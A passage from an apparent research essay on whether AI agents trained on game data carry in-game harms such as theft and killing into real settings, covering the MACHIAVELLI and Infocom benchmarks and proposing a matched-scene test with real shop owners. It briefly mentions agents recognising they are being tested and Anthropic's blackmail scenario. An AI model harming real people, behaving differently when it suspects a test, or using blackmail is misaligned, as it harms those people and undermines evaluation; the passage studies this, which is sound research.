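If the agent would kill with probability 80% and the classifier gives killing 10%, then α = 0.5 averages the two to 45%. This needs no retraining, so a developer could in principle keep the skill an agent learned from games and adjust its norms later. In this case, the agent lost about half its points. With the penalty during training, it lost far fewer points, and violations still fell close to the random agent's level.

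### When the harm is legitimate play

One objection to both collections is that harm inside a game may be legitimate play. In *Zork*, one of the Infocom adventures, the player breaks into a house and takes what she finds, because that is how the game works. The labels classify each act as if the story were real, as the philosophers' definition of virtual murder does. A low immorality score in *Zork* does not by itself show that a player treats people better in real life than someone with a high score.

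Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this. They call an act immoral if it has bad aspects, even when other considerations outweigh them, and they strongly discourage using their labels to govern agents in real use. But a licence usually does more than outweigh a complaint, since poker players have no complaint against an opponent who bluffs in the first place.

Context changes people's judgements even within a story. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed people 210 of the marked scenes, each with the fifteen turns before it. The raters considered 81% of the scenes morally significant, but they agreed with the original label on whether the act was good or bad only 67% of the time, and matched it in every detail 24% of the time. The raters used the same definitions as the students, so these figures don't measure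 how many of the acts they would have excused as play.

MACHIAVELLI's labels are even less sensitive to circumstances. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that each label is fixed and belongs to the scene that an option leads to. An agent that steals because it believes the shopkeeper is software therefore gets the same label as one that steals from someone it believes is a person. A test for import has to distinguish between these two agents.

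The benchmarks therefore measure how much an agent behaves in games in ways that would be wrong outside them. A high score is a reason to look for import, but it cannot show that import has occurred, because the agent never leaves the game. Many of the agents also learned by earning points rather than from human gameplay.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues compared two agents that chose among commands suggested by a language model trained on demonstrations. The first agent's model was trained on transcripts of people playing more than 500 other text games. The second agent's model was also trained on transcripts from software that plays perfectly. With the added transcripts, the harm score rose from 1.48 to 2.16, while the share of the games completed rose only from 3.39% to 3.62%. None of the test games were in the transcripts, so the added demonstrations seem to have made the agent more harmful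 in games it had not seen. The extra harm came from adding perfect play, not human play, which makes sense if games often reward harm.

The same researchers tried selecting individual acts instead of whole games. They asked a model trained on people's everyday moral judgements how likely each command in the transcripts was to be bad, and multiplied that command's weight in training by

1 − P(bad).

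So a command with a 90% chance of being bad got a tenth of its usual weight. The resulting agent had a harm score of 1.26 and completed 3.76% of the games, both better than the results of the agent that used the same transcripts without weighting. The two agents differed in other ways too, so the weighting may not explain the whole gap.

This kind of selection could keep *Fallout 3* in the archive while giving less weight only to the murders. It would be harder to apply to video, though, because a button press doesn't show what the offence is the way the command "steal the lamp" does.

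### A test with matched scenes

A direct test of import would put agents in pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a real person is affected. Suppose an agent controls a figure in an online shop and has to bring a lamp to the door. It can take the lamp from the counter at once, or ring a bell and wait 20 seconds for the owner to hand one over. In the software version, the owner is a non-player character. In the real version, the lamp belongs to a participant in the study, who can exchange it for five dollars at the end. The two versions look the same except for a line of text at the top of the screen that identifies the version.

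If the owners agreed beforehand that the agent might rob them, they would be like poker players, and the agent would be allowed to take the lamp. The researchers could instead tell them only that a software assistant will be handling the goods, then compensate them for any losses. An ethics committee would have to approve this, as with any study that withholds information from its participants.

Before testing any agent, the researchers should show the scenes to people and ask what is acceptable in each version. They would keep only the pairs in which nearly everyone accepts the agent taking the lamp from the software owner but condemns it for taking the lamp from the real one. They would probably have to discard many scenes, since agreement over the Infocom labels was low.

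The researchers would then train three groups of agents from the same starting model. The first would learn from ordinary gameplay. The second would learn from equally long recordings of the same games, played by people they had told, as in BASALT, to treat every figure as a person. The third would learn the controls from recordings of people moving objects around empty rooms.

The comparison agents need this training because an unskilled agent might not steal simply because it couldn't. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model behind SIMA 2 completed only 3.2% of the team's game tasks, so it would rarely manage to steal a lamp. All three groups should also encounter the shop for the first time in the test. Abi Raad and colleagues did something similar in the first SIMA project, where they trained separate agents, each with one game left out, and tested each agent on the game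 it hadn't seen.

Next, the researchers would check each agent's competence by telling it to take the lamp and, on another occasion, to ring the bell and wait. They would count only the scenes in which it can do both. Abi Raad and colleagues similarly recommend giving several instructions from the same starting point, because an agent that sees a knife and a carrot may start chopping regardless of what the user says. In the scored trials, the researchers would tell the agent only to bring a lamp to the door.

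The table gives invented rates of taking the lamp for agents that have learned different things.

| What the agent learned | Software owner | Real owner |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday norms, applied everywhere | 5% | 5% |
| Both sets of norms, and when each applies | 60% | 5% |
| Play norms, applied everywhere | 60% | 60% |

The measure of import is the rate at which the gameplay agents rob real owners minus the rate for agents trained on instructed players. If the rates were 60% and 5%, gameplay would have added 55 percentage points. The comparison is needed because the starting model might already have been inclined to steal.

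An agent that had learned only skill could also produce the last row, since taking the lamp is quicker. The agents trained in empty rooms show how often that happens. Adding scenes in which the owner answers the bell at once would also help. An agent that only minimises time would then have no reason to prefer taking the lamp, but one that had copied players' habit of helping themselves might still take it. The researchers could also include acts that players condemn, such as wrecking a teammate's work. An agent that had learned play norms, rather than general ruthlessness, should avoid these even inside a game.

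Researchers need about 430 independent scenes for each agent to have an 80% chance of telling a theft rate of 10% from one of 5%. If an agent robbed all 430 owners, repaying them would cost $2,150. Training would cost more, because each group would need several copies of the model. Copies trained in the same way can behave very differently, as the ten that learned Hitler's biography did, so a result that depended on one copy would be weak evidence.

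Some agents would probably remark that they were in an experiment, and the researchers should record when they do. Unlike the executive in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the owners are real and lose something when the agent takes the lamp, so an agent that correctly concluded it was in a test would still be wrong to infer that nobody was affected.

The researchers could also repeat the test in the same shop drawn as a cartoon, generated as a photorealistic scene, and built in a real room with a camera and a robot arm. If the agents stole less from real owners as the shop looked more realistic, they would be relying on appearance to tell when play norms apply.

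Another version would have a real owner but no line of text saying so. If the gameplay agents took a real person's lamp only in this version, they would have learned both sets of norms but lacked the information to choose between them, and a developer could try to supply that information. If they took the lamp even when the screen said that it belonged to a person, telling them more about the situation would probably not help, and the developer would have to change their training data.
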